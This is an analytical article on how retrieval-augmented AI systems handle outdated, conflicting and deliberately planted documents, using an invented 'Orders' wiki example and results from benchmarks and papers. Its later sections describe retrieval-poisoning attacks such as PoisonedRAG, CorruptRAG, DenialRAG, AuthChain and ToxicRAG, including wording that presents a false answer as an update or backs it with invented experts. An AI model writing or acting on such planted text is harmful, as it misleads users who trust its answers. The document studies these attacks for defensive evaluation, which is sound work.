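A search system shouldn't always return the newest page, because the right version depends on the question. A team that still runs an old release needs the old instructions. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) makes the same point about law: answering a question about a constitutional article as it stood in 1999 requires the text in force that year, and a similarity search has no principled way to select it.

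Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025), in *VersionRAG*, built a system that stores versions as part of its index. It organises documents in a graph, a network of linked records, with five levels:

- categories, which group related documents
- documents
- versions of each document, linked in order
- the passages in each version
- changes between one version and the next

A language model reads the first pages of each file to find its title and version. If the file is a changelog, the model extracts the listed changes. Otherwise the software compares consecutive versions line by line, and the model describes each difference. The model classifies each question as being about content, available versions or changes, and extracts any version number. For a content question, the system can limit the embedding search to passages from that version.

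The researchers wrote 100 questions about 34 documents (some 710 pages) from three widely used software projects, Node.js, Apache Spark and Bootstrap. They compared VersionRAG with two other systems. One was an ordinary RAG system that used embedding search and the top five passages. The other was GraphRAG, which uses a language model to extract entities and relationships from the text but doesn't record the order of versions. These are the results with DeepSeek-R1 70B, the best of the three language models they tried.

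| Type of question | Number | Ordinary RAG | GraphRAG | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple content | 20 | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| Complex content | 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Content of a named version | 20 | 55% | 100% (probably 45%) | 100% |
| Which versions exist | 20 | 35% | 80% | 100% |
| Changes listed in a changelog | 10 | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Undocumented changes | 10 | 0% | 10% | 60% |
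| All questions | 100 | 58% | 64% | 90% |

The 100% figure for GraphRAG on named versions appears to be a mistake in the paper. At 100%, GraphRAG would have answered 75 questions correctly, not 64. Its reported average of 70% across the three kinds of content question is also correct only if the true figure is 45%.

Ordinary RAG answered 11 of the 20 named-version questions, and VersionRAG answered all 20. One question was about the stability of a Node.js function in version 23.11.0. Ordinary RAG retrieved the right passage and a nearly identical one from 22.14.0, which contained a different answer. VersionRAG searched only the passages from 23.11.0.

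The result for undocumented changes is much weaker. Six correct answers out of ten is better than none, but with so few questions, each one changes the score by ten percentage points. The system answered four correctly with GPT-4o Mini and only one with Llama 3 8B. It also got only one right when GPT-4o Mini built the graph and DeepSeek answered the questions. Undocumented changes are common in internal systems, where a team may move an endpoint and edit the page without writing a changelog.

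VersionRAG's advantage also depended heavily on the language model. On questions about named versions, it led ordinary RAG by 45 percentage points with DeepSeek and 20 with GPT-4o Mini, but with Llama 3 8B all three systems scored 40%. The same model both built the index and interpreted the questions, so a weak one could cause errors at either stage. Llama identified the type of question correctly 76% of the time, compared with 92% for DeepSeek.

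The ordinary RAG system in the comparison had no keyword search or version filter, so the experiment can't show whether VersionRAG needed its graph or whether a version label on every passage would have worked as well for content questions. The documents were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Huwiler and colleagues acknowledge that the set is small and covers only technical documentation, and that indexing may fail if the version appears only in a file name or follows an unusual scheme. The named-version questions all included the version number, which many real questions omit.

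### Ranking and filtering the Orders pages

Suppose an engineer asks, "Which client library version does Orders need?" The search returns these passages, with invented scores.

| Rank | Passage | Client version in the text | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old Orders page, client section | 4.8 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Old Orders page, overlapping passage | 4.8 | 0.86 |
| 3 | Current Orders page, client section | 5.2 | 0.85 |
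| 4 | Payments page, client section | 3.1 | 0.72 |

The old page might score slightly higher because its wording nearly matches the engineer's query, while the current page includes a few sentences on how to migrate. If the system gives the model only two passages, the model never receives the correct version. With a top-k of five, it receives both versions, and the old one appears twice.

A filter can remove the old page before ranking. Elastic's *How to defend your RAG system from context poisoning* gives the example of a search for instructions on setting up authentication. Without a filter, hybrid search returns pages for versions 9, 7 and 6 of a product, with scores of 24.5, 23.8 and 22.9. Filtering by date and publication status leaves only version 9. Elastic sells the search software, and the scores must be illustrative because the rank fusion in the example can't produce numbers that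 large. But scores this close together are realistic, and filtering is a realistic remedy when the metadata is complete.

Suppose each Orders passage is labelled with the release it describes, 4 or 5, and the filter admits only release 5. The engineer didn't mention a release, so someone must have set 5 as the default, and must remember to change it when release 6 comes out. If some passages are unlabelled, the result depends on how the filter treats them.

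| Page without a label | Filter rejects unlabelled passages | Filter admits unlabelled passages |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Current page only | Current page only |
| Old page | Current page only | Old page first, then current page |
| Current page | Neither page | Current page only |
| Both | Neither page | Old page first, then current page |

Old pages are the most likely to lack a label, since many predate the company's labels. A filter that admits unlabelled passages then leaves the original ranking unchanged. Rejecting them is safer for this question, but it also hides every accurate unlabelled page, perhaps including the only copy of an emergency procedure.

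Even if every page were labeled, the filter would not catch the "Orders upgrade notes", the page into which an engineer pasted the assistant's wrong answer. The engineer wrote the notes while working on release 5 and would naturally label them 5. The filter would remove the old page but let through the notes, which give the client version as 4.8.

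## What a model does when the only page it is given is wrong

If the search returns only the "Orders upgrade notes", the model receives one client version, 4.8, and no text that contradicts it. It can repeat 4.8, answer from prior knowledge, or decline to answer. Researchers usually test which of these happens by asking a model the same question twice, once without documents and once with a false one, and comparing the answers.

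### How confidence and plausibility affect the answer

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) reported early measurements in *ClashEval*. They asked six models of the time 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. Each question came with a document whose answer they had altered by varying amounts. They multiplied most numbers by factors between 0.1 and 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with variants that ranged from slight to comical.

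The table covers the cases in which either the model's unaided answer or the document was correct, but not both.

| Model | Document wrong: model repeated it | Document wrong: model kept its correct answer | Document right: model followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 59% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 44% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 39% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 21% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 33% | 90% |
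| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 24% | 84% |

The remaining answers matched neither source. GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one about twice as often as Claude Opus did, although GPT-4o ranked higher in general model comparisons at the time.

Across the whole set, models adopted a document's value less often the further it lay from the expected one. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg according to the reference source. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It adopted a false 45 mg from the document, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg or 3 mg. Its own answer was also wrong, so rejecting a bad page doesn't guarantee a good answer. This tendency to reject extreme values offers little protection against outdated pages, because their values tend to look reasonable.

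Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues estimated confidence from the probability a model assigned to the words of the answer it gave without the document. Each extra 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the rate of following the document by 4.5 points in the subject with the largest effect and by about 1 point in the subject with the smallest. Even with the largest effect, a model that was 90% confident would follow the document only 18 points less often than one that was 50% confident.

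### How the prompt changes the result

These rates also depend on how the developer tells the model to use documents. When Wu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to adhere strictly to the supplied text, it followed the text more often than when they invited it to use reasonable judgement. With the looser wording, the model's confidence in its own answer also had more effect on whether it followed the text.

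A strict instruction can stop a model from using its prior knowledge at all. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with an instruction to answer only from the retrieved passages or reply that it lacked enough information. The model answered 77.6% of questions correctly when the passages were accurate, but declined to answer in all 147 runs when they were true but irrelevant. Yet it answered 83.7% correctly with no passages and a different instruction that let it use its own knowledge.

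Fasolino also altered the retrieved passages. When all three were false, the model failed on 72% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Many of these failures were refusals rather than repeated falsehoods, and the test used only 37 different questions. But the model repeated substituted names and numbers in about 15% of cases, compared with 1% for an inserted "not", which suggests that it may also repeat wrong version numbers.

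Some developers change how the model picks its words. AdaCAD, for example, gives retrieved text more influence when it disagrees with the model's prior knowledge. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) tested it on questions that the model answered correctly without help. The model went wrong on 20% of the false texts without AdaCAD and 70% with it. The size of the disagreement was the same whether the model was right or wrong, so it was no guide to which source to favour.

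### RAGSTRESS: five models with only damaged pages

Yang and colleagues tested newer models with RAGSTRESS, the benchmark that showed Llama 3.1 8B falling almost to the level of guessing. They turned 14,042 exam questions into short reference articles and had another model, Claude 3 Haiku, write 12 damaged versions of each. These covered four kinds of damage at three levels of severity:

- factual corruption, which replaces the correct answer with a plausible wrong one
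- contradiction, which keeps the correct answer but adds a statement that another one is correct
- numeric typo, which drops, adds or swaps digits in a number
- relevance poisoning, which adds a few sentences on another subject

All 182,546 articles went into one document store, and a filter controlled which of them the search could return. This produced 15 conditions: no documents, accurate documents only, a mixture of everything, and each of the 12 kinds of damage separately. Five models answered 700 questions in every condition, for 52,500 answers in total. The researchers measure harm as the drop in accuracy from the condition with accurate documents:

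Δ(M, t, s) = Acc(M, clean) − Acc(M, t, s)

where M is the model, t the type of damage and s its severity. The table shows the accuracy figures behind this, averaged over the three severities.

| Model | No documents | Accurate documents | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Numeric typo | Relevance poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 74.7% | 89.2% | 96.2% | 99.3% |
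| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 52.2% | 51.0% | 92.2% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 50.4% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 29.9% | 42.1% | 92.5% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 27.2% | 31.7% | 88.6% | 94.0% |

With accurate documents, all five models scored between 98.6% and 100%, so a test on a clean document store would have shown little difference between them. With factually corrupted documents, Opus's score fell by 25 percentage points and Qwen's by 70. Every model did worse with the corrupted documents than with none.

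How much a model knew didn't predict how well it resisted wrong pages. Qwen answered more questions correctly than Opus without documents, but its accuracy under factual corruption was less than half of Opus's. A model can evidently know an answer and still abandon it when a page contradicts it. Five models are too few to show what makes one more resistant than another.

Severity made little difference for factual corruption, where no model's score varied by more than four points. Its effect was less predictable for contradictions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% when the added statement was moderately assertive, but about 56% when it was hedged or blunt. Another model assigned those severity levels and no human checked them, so the pattern may come from the way Haiku wrote the sentences.

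The test differs from ordinary use of a wiki in two ways that could affect the results in opposite directions. Each article includes a statement that its answer reflects established knowledge and comes from authoritative references, which may make a false answer more persuasive. The exam format also always includes the correct answer among the options, which may help the model choose it, whereas an engineer who asks which client version Orders needs doesn't list 5.2 as one of four choices.

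### Why the numeric typo result is not reassuring

Even Llama stayed above 88% in the numeric typo column, but this doesn't show that a wrong digit does little harm. Every article names the correct option by letter, the typos left that letter unchanged, and the scoring program checked only the letter in the model's reply.

An invented question in the same format asks for the current Orders client version and offers A) 4.8, B) 5.2, C) 5.0 and D) 6.1. The damaged article gives the correct answer as B) 52, with the decimal point missing. The model can match the letter, reply "B" and score full marks without detecting the error. A real wiki page would have no answer letter, only 52 or, more dangerously, 5.3, and the engineer needs the number itself.

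Yang and colleagues chose this definition deliberately. They class numeric typos as damage that makes a page less useful without making its answer false, so the result is sound for what they measured. The factual corruption column is a closer comparison for a wrong version number or endpoint, because it covers pages whose answers are false.

### When an old page overturns a correct answer

Both of these benchmarks used artificial errors. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) used statements that had once been true. They collected 317 reversals, cases in which an official source had replaced an earlier recommendation or rule: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One of the legal reversals is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overturn the Chevron doctrine, which for four decades had required courts to defer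 to federal agencies.

Their poisoning rate counts only questions that a model answers correctly without documents:

poisoning rate = correct answers lost after reading the outdated text / correct answers without documents

This separates the harm done by the page from mistakes the model would have made without it. An answer counts as lost if it is no longer clearly up to date, so vague replies count as well as outdated ones. Another model judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 185 of 200.

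In the mildest version, the prompt included the old recommendation with its year but didn't say how to treat it. On medical questions, this overturned 30% of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% from Qwen2.5 7B. Adding an instruction to follow the dated documentation over prior knowledge raised the rates to 66% and 75%. These percentages come from 53 and 51 questions, but for each model, the instruction turned 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

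Many companies give their assistants this kind of instruction because internal pages should override a model's general knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues also tested the instruction with up-to-date text instead of outdated text. The models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions, and no previously correct answer became wrong. The instruction works as intended when the page is right, so the errors it causes when the page is wrong are easy to miss in testing.

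Under that instruction, the rates varied considerably by subject.

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Software was the most resistant subject for three of the four models, with rates of 17% to 35%. Without the instruction, the two small models lost 16% and 29% of their correct software answers. Models may be more resistant on software because tutorials, forum posts and release notes all mention when a popular library drops a function, so models learn the replacement well. Nobody writes tutorials about the Orders client, so the software column is less relevant to internal services than it may seem.

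A separate stress test used GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents. One outdated text overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, or 89%. The rates were much lower outside medicine, at 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The last two samples are too small to support a precise rate, but the medical result shows that an outdated text can mislead even a model that is highly accurate without documents.

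Models also know recent changes least well. In a related test, all 12 models scored higher on medical reversals settled years before the models were released than on recent ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 100% on the older reversals and 64% on the recent ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% and 87%. The two sets contained different questions, so the recent ones may simply have been harder. If the gap is real, models have the least knowledge to contradict an outdated page just after a change, when document stores are also likely to contain many such pages.

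### Dates compared with a stated end of validity

The old texts in these tests carried a year, and the models followed them anyway. Ahmed and colleagues examined this more closely with 50 reversals for which official sources clearly showed when the old recommendation stopped applying. They gave four models the old evidence and asked them to choose between the old and new answers. They asked each question twice, dated once before the evidence expired and once after, and changed nothing else.

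A model that understood the dates would choose the old answer at the first date and the new answer at the second. The researchers scored this as a gap:

gap = share of old answers while the evidence is valid − share of old answers after it expires

A model that always follows the evidence scores 0, and one that switches every time scores 1. In two other versions of the test, the prompt also included a sentence or a small table showing when the evidence stopped applying.

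| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models made the required switch in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases when given dates alone, but in 47 to 50 when the end of validity was stated. The small models improved much less.

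The difference makes sense because a document's date doesn't show whether anyone has since replaced its advice, so a model has to rely on other information or guess. Once the text gives an end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Ahmed and colleagues found signs of this comparison inside the large models. They copied the internal state linked to the earlier question date into the prompt with the later date, and this shifted the model back towards the old answer. The same procedure at the document's date, which was identical in both prompts, had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also helped the models compare ordinary numbers.

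For the old Orders page, a label such as "valid until the release of version 5.2 in March" should therefore help more than "last updated in January". But the experiment tested dates, so a range of versions might not work as well. The model also had only two answers to choose from, one of them correct. In a real system, the prompt would have to include today's date, and someone would have to add the end date once the new version came out, when they could just as easily correct the page.

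### Noticing a problem and acting on it

A model may label a page as outdated and still answer from it. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues asked two small models to label medical recommendations as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded. In a separate prompt, with an instruction to follow the document, it answered questions from the same recommendations and still lost 35 of 53 correct answers.

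Llama also labelled 39 of the 87 up-to-date recommendations as superseded, so its labels were less accurate than they first appear. Qwen instead marked 76 of the outdated recommendations as uncertain. Neither model reliably identified which advice had changed, and labelling advice as superseded or uncertain did little to prevent wrong answers.

In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) call it context compliance when retrieved text controls the answer despite conflicting with the model's prior knowledge. They point out that the final answer alone can't show whether this has happened. Their example is a page claiming that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. If a model given that page says it doesn't, the model may have spotted the error, or it may have ignored the page and would have ignored a correct one too.

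In a worst-case test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 500 questions about popular misconceptions, with the misconception supplied as the only document. It got 15.0% right. The same questions weren't tested without a document, so it's unclear how many the model would have answered correctly without the misconception.

In a broader test with 2,250 altered texts, the same model scored 63.0%, compared with 44.7% without any document. An alteration often changed one statement and left other useful evidence intact, so an altered text could still help the model answer correctly. The 37% of wrong answers therefore does not measure how often false text misled the model. Three Claude models scored between 76% and 79%, but Gemini had generated the alterations, which may have made the test harder for Gemini.

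Chen and colleagues then prompted the model to write down the document's answer and its own, compare them, isolate the statement that caused any disagreement, and check that statement against established history or science. This raised Gemini's accuracy from 15.0% to 62.0% on the misconceptions and from 63.0% to 78.1% on the altered texts, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.2% on unaltered texts. That loss would outweigh the gains in a document store where most pages are right.

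The written steps also don't reliably show why a model chose its answer. When the researchers inserted a false line into the steps, stating that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the document, Gemini's accuracy fell to 28.0%. The same insertion barely changed the Claude models' answers. An engineer who reads that an assistant has checked a page for conflicts can't assume that the check influenced the answer.

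### Facts the model has never seen

In nearly all of these tests, the model had some knowledge that could contradict the false page. If models need that knowledge to reject a false page, they should rarely reject one about the Orders endpoint, which was not in the model's training data.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, tested the first part of that argument using invented subjects. For each of 122 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a place, they collected 50 real names and had GPT-4 make up 50 more. They put short statements in front of questions about these names and measured how strongly the answers depended on the statements. Their susceptibility score is

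susceptibility = H(A) − H(A | C)

where A is the model's answer, C is the statement placed before the question, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the answer when we don't know which statement the model received, and the second is what remains once we do. Suppose, for illustration, that each statement names one of eight ports, all equally likely. A model that always copies the port would score ln 8, or about 2.08, while one that gives the same port every time would score 0.

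Real names had lower scores than invented ones, and the difference generally grew with model size. In one model that Du and colleagues studied in detail, names that were common in the training data also had lower scores. This supports the idea that familiarity makes a model less susceptible to wrong context. But they tested the Pythia models, which are small by present standards, and gave them single sentences instead of documents. They also measured shifts in the probability of the next word. The scores therefore don't show how often a current assistant would repeat a wrong endpoint.

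Tests with true pages about unfamiliar facts give better evidence of the likely size of the problem. *ClashEval* included news questions about events too recent for its six models to know about. The models answered 6% to 11% of these questions correctly without a document and 91% to 97% with the correct one. Ahmed and colleagues found much the same with medical questions that models had answered wrongly without documents. When given one up-to-date text and told to follow it, the models answered correctly 97% to 100% of the time.

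If a page gives a false endpoint in the same format and style as a true one, nothing in the prompt or the model's training distinguishes the two, so the model should repeat the false endpoint about as often as it would the true one. If it answers correctly from 95 of 100 true pages about private facts, it should also repeat the error from about 95 of 100 equally plausible false pages.

This is an inference, because none of these studies measured how often a current model repeats false statements about an organisation's private facts, and several of their designs rule it out. The poisoning rate is divided by the number of questions a model can answer without documents, which would be zero or close to it for a test made up entirely of private facts. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) likewise calculates its override rate only from questions the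 model already answers correctly. Fasolino states that the results, which concern famous people and places, can't predict what happens with facts outside the training data.

The altered news documents in *ClashEval* come closest to a direct test. Wu and colleagues plotted how often models adopted the altered values but didn't report a separate overall rate for news. They note that a model's confidence mattered less for news than for other subjects, which fits the argument, since the models had so little relevant knowledge. The test still isn't fully direct, because a model with no information about a particular basketball game has still learned roughly how many points a player can score.

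General knowledge could help a model catch errors in private facts too. It might flag a port number above 65,535, the highest that exists, or a jump from version 4.8 to version 52, but it would have no reason to flag 4.8 itself, even if it were wrong. General knowledge can also mislead the model. If a company deliberately runs a database on an unusual port, the model may treat the correct page as a mistake because the port differs from the usual one.

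They may also count against a method that Wu and colleagues tried. Their software generated one answer with the document and one without, ranked each by confidence against other answers of the same type, and kept the one that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the share of answers in which it wrongly rejected the document also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. For the Orders endpoint, the answer without the document would be a guess. The software would either keep the page's answer, right or wrong, or use the guess instead of the only source that could be correct.

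The failover steps on the old Orders page are a partial exception, because they aren't entirely private. The server names are specific to the company, but the reason for stopping writes on the old primary before promoting the replica applies to many databases, and a model has probably read about it in training. It might notice that the old page has the steps in the wrong order. We can't tell from results on exam answers and drug doses whether it would point out the error or follow the page, as the models did with medical advice they knew to be out of date.

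## What happens when correct and incorrect pages are retrieved together

With a top-k of five, the search for the Orders client version returns two passages that give the wrong version, 4.8, and one that gives 5.2. The model now has evidence against 4.8, but it needs some way to choose, and counting passages would lead it to 4.8.

The choice can also depend on which passage comes first, looks newer or sounds more official, and on whether one explicitly rejects the other. Researchers have measured all these effects, some with ordinary outdated text and others with text written to deceive.

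### Outdated passages beside current ones

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested three models on facts that had changed on Wikipedia. They found the changes by comparing sentences in monthly copies from June to November 2024. A language model then wrote a question about each change, along with the current and the outdated answer. The full set has 96,124 questions, and the researchers used 10,000 of them in the test.

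The prompt included the current date, each document's last-modified date and an instruction to prioritise the most recent information. Another model graded the answers as correct, wrong or undecided. Every prompt in the table contains one current passage and two others on a similar subject that don't answer the question. The columns compare results with and without one outdated passage.

| Model | Correct, without outdated passage | Correct, with it | Wrong, without outdated passage | Wrong, with it |
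|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 69% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

The outdated passage lowered the largest model's accuracy by 12 percentage points and that of the other two by more than 20, and it made wrong answers at least three times as common. Passages that didn't contain the answer did little harm. Raising their number from two to six lowered Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

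These conditions resemble the Orders case fairly closely. The outdated passages came from earlier versions of the same articles, so they were very similar to the current ones. Ouyang and colleagues list this similarity as a limitation because outdated text on the web is more varied, but old and new versions of a wiki page are often just as alike. Many of the changes were probably also too recent for the models to have learned, although a model that had learned the outdated value might favour it.

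Passage order also affected accuracy, but the better order depended on the model. When the prompt contained only the two conflicting passages, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions correctly with the current passage first and 75% with it last. Llama 3.1 8B scored 71% and 64%. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the current passage last, scoring 70%, compared with 42% when it came first. Sorting passages newest first would therefore help the Llama models but badly hurt Qwen2.5 7B, so a developer could lose the benefit by switching models.

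Unlike a model with a single old text, these models had both passages, both dates and an instruction to prefer the newer passage, so they only had to compare the dates. Even with the passages in the more favourable order, Llama 3.1 70B answered 6% of questions wrongly and Qwen 9%.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell which passage was current. When Llama 3.1 70B judged both passages correctly, it answered 93% of the questions correctly. When it misjudged both, it answered 25% correctly and 73% wrongly. When it recognised the old passage as outdated but did not recognise the other as current, 36% of its answers were wrong.

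Favoring recent documents in the search can exclude current documents as well as outdated ones. Without this preference, the top five results of the researchers' simulated search engine included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. With it, the figures fell to 70% for current documents and 50% for outdated ones.

### When most retrieved passages contain damage

Yang and colleagues tested a much higher proportion of damaged pages in RAGSTRESS by letting the search return any version of an article, accurate or damaged. Damaged versions made up about 79% of the retrieved passages. Even so, accuracy ranged from 74.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 95.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

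It would be easy to conclude that a model can cope with a store in which four pages out of five are wrong. But "damaged" doesn't mean "false" here. Two of the four kinds of damage, numeric typos and off-topic additions, leave the correct option in place. Suppose that the damaged passages were spread evenly across the four kinds. Of every 100 retrieved passages, roughly:

- 21 would be accurate
- 40 would contain a typo or off-topic sentences but still name the correct option
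- 20 would name both the correct option and a wrong one
- 20 would name only a wrong option

About 60 of the 100 would then support only the correct answer, so a model that counted passages would usually get it right. The false passages may also have disagreed with one another, because the researchers asked for a different kind of wrong option at each level of severity. Errors in a wiki are more likely to agree, since people copy them. If the "Orders upgrade notes" also reach the top five, three passages give 4.8 and one gives 5.2.

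Yang and colleagues warn against treating the mixed store as a worst case. With only factual corruption, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 scored about the same, but with the mixed store, DeepSeek scored 91% and Sonnet 82%. A company that tested only a mixed store would therefore think DeepSeek was much safer. Sonnet also did slightly worse with the mixed store than with no documents.

The researchers left varying the share of damaged passages to future work, so the benchmark can't show how many false passages it takes to outweigh a correct one.

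### From five planted documents to one

Attack studies come closer to answering that, because the researchers control how many false documents they add for each question. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues added five and reported a success rate of about 90%. The rate was 97% on Natural Questions, a set of search questions with answers in Wikipedia, where the store held 2,681,468 genuine passages. The attacker in that test chose the question and the false answer but couldn't read the store, query the language model or examine the search model.

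Zou and colleagues planted five texts among millions, but the model received only the top-k passages from the search. Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters* that k was five, so the planted texts could fill the entire prompt. Zou and colleagues also designed each text to produce the false answer even when the model received no other text. Their result is closer to a search that returns only wrong pages than to a conflict between right and wrong ones.

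PoisonedRAG works much less well with only one text per question. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, measured success rates of 33% to 68% on Natural Questions across eight models. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, measured 30% to 46% across four. Having fewer copies probably explains some of the drop but may not explain all of it, because these tests used different models and questions from the original PoisonedRAG study.

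### How wording can make one document win

A single false document can be more effective if it addresses the correct answer instead of ignoring it. CorruptRAG, an attack that Zhang, Chen and colleagues published in 2025, presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as its replacement. Korn cites success rates of 95% and 97% for CorruptRAG's two variants on Natural Questions. DenialRAG names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. AuthChain, another attack from 2025, attributes the false answer to invented experts and institutions.

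Zhurekbay and colleagues tested one variant of CorruptRAG and the other attacks on the same eight models. Their attacker could add one document but couldn't see the search model, the language model or the rest of the store. In DenialRAG, the attacker also knows the correct answer and can write at most 100 words. The search returned five passages, and the researchers kept only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The table gives the success rate for 100 questions from the Natural Questions dataset.

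| Model | Plain assertion (PoisonedRAG) | Invented authority (AuthChain) | Claimed update (CorruptRAG) | Explicit denial (DenialRAG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 87% | 77% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 83% | 66% | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 73% | 79% | 84% |
| GPT-5 mini | 50% | 65% | 83% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 51% | 44% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 60% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 38% | 76% | 44% |
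| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49% | 48% | 60% | 60% |

Invented authority helped a lot against the small models but did no better than plain assertion against GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek. Adding more invented authorities may not help either, since success changed little when Lu and colleagues varied the number from 5 to 25 in their own attack.

The claimed update was the most effective of the four against GPT-5.5. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can use its prior knowledge to reject a plain contradiction, but can't tell from memory whether a fact has changed since its training. This kind of error is hard to resist because genuine corrections also describe the old value as outdated, so a model that ignored such statements would miss real updates to a wiki.

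The four attacks differ in several ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of any one feature. In a more controlled test, removing only the denial from DenialRAG's text lowered the success rate by an average of 17.1 points across four models and three sets of questions.

The scoring probably exaggerates some of these rates, because it counts an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the reply mentions 4.8 only to warn against it. Korn excluded such replies in a test with 921 questions and ten retrieved passages. He measured 83% for CorruptRAG against GPT-5 mini, the same as Zhurekbay's group, so the exaggeration may be small for that attack.

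Pages written in good faith also contain explicit denials. The old Orders page might include a warning not to upgrade to version 5, written while that version was still in testing. The warning was good advice then, but it now rejects the correct version. By the same reasoning, the current page might be more effective if it stated that 4.8 no longer works, rather than mentioning only 5.2. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested only false denials, so the effect of true ones is a guess.

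Passage order had much less effect on DenialRAG than on the outdated passages in HoH. On Natural Questions, Mistral's rate stayed between 93% and 95%, and Llama's between 89% and 93%, wherever the planted passage appeared among the five. One likely reason is that the planted passage explained how to resolve the conflict.

Adding 19 genuine passages to a prompt that contained only the planted one barely helped. Mistral's rate rose from 87% to 93%, and Llama's fell from 86% to 83%. But genuine passages don't necessarily contain the answer. Nineteen pages about other parts of Orders wouldn't contradict 4.8 the way a second page giving 5.2 would.

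ToxicRAG combines a claimed update with invented authorities. Lu and colleagues report success rates of 61% to 91% with one planted document per question, on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their test stores were very small. For Natural Questions, the 100 planted documents shared an index with only 115 to 127 genuine passages and made up 47% of the passages retrieved. The success rates were lowest, at 61% to 63%, for the question set with the largest store, which held 9,139 genuine passages. That set also had different questions, so store size may not be the reason.

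The results vary between runs as well. With the same listed settings, ToxicRAG's success rate against Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions is 88% in the main results and 71% in a later comparison of search models. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no uncertainty intervals and that they may not have tested every attack on the same questions. ToxicRAG's lead of 0 to 11 points over earlier attacks could therefore be partly due to chance.

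### Four designs given the same false document

The systems so far search once and pass the results to the model. Korn compared that design with three others, all using GPT-5 mini:

- Single search: the model receives ten passages and answers.
- Agentic: the model runs its own searches and can repeat them in different words.
- Debate: ten copies of the model each read one passage and exchange answers over several rounds, and another copy writes the final reply.
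- Recursive: the system collects every passage from the articles it finds, about 2,600 in a typical case, and the model writes code to filter and compare them.

He used the 921 Natural Questions mentioned above, selected so that the first ten results included a passage with the correct answer. He tested each design with one false document per question, in two versions. The first was a plainly worded false passage, which he treats as a stand-in for an ordinary error, and the second was CorruptRAG's. The last two columns count only questions that the design answered correctly without the false document and for which the search found the false document when it was present.

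| Design | Correct with a clean store | Misled by the plain false passage | Misled by CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Three of the designs were equally accurate with a clean store, but their resistance to the same false document differed greatly. A company that compares designs only on clean documents would see no reason to choose the slower ones. The median answer took 6.4 seconds with a single search, 11.0 with the agentic design and 79.5 with the recursive one.

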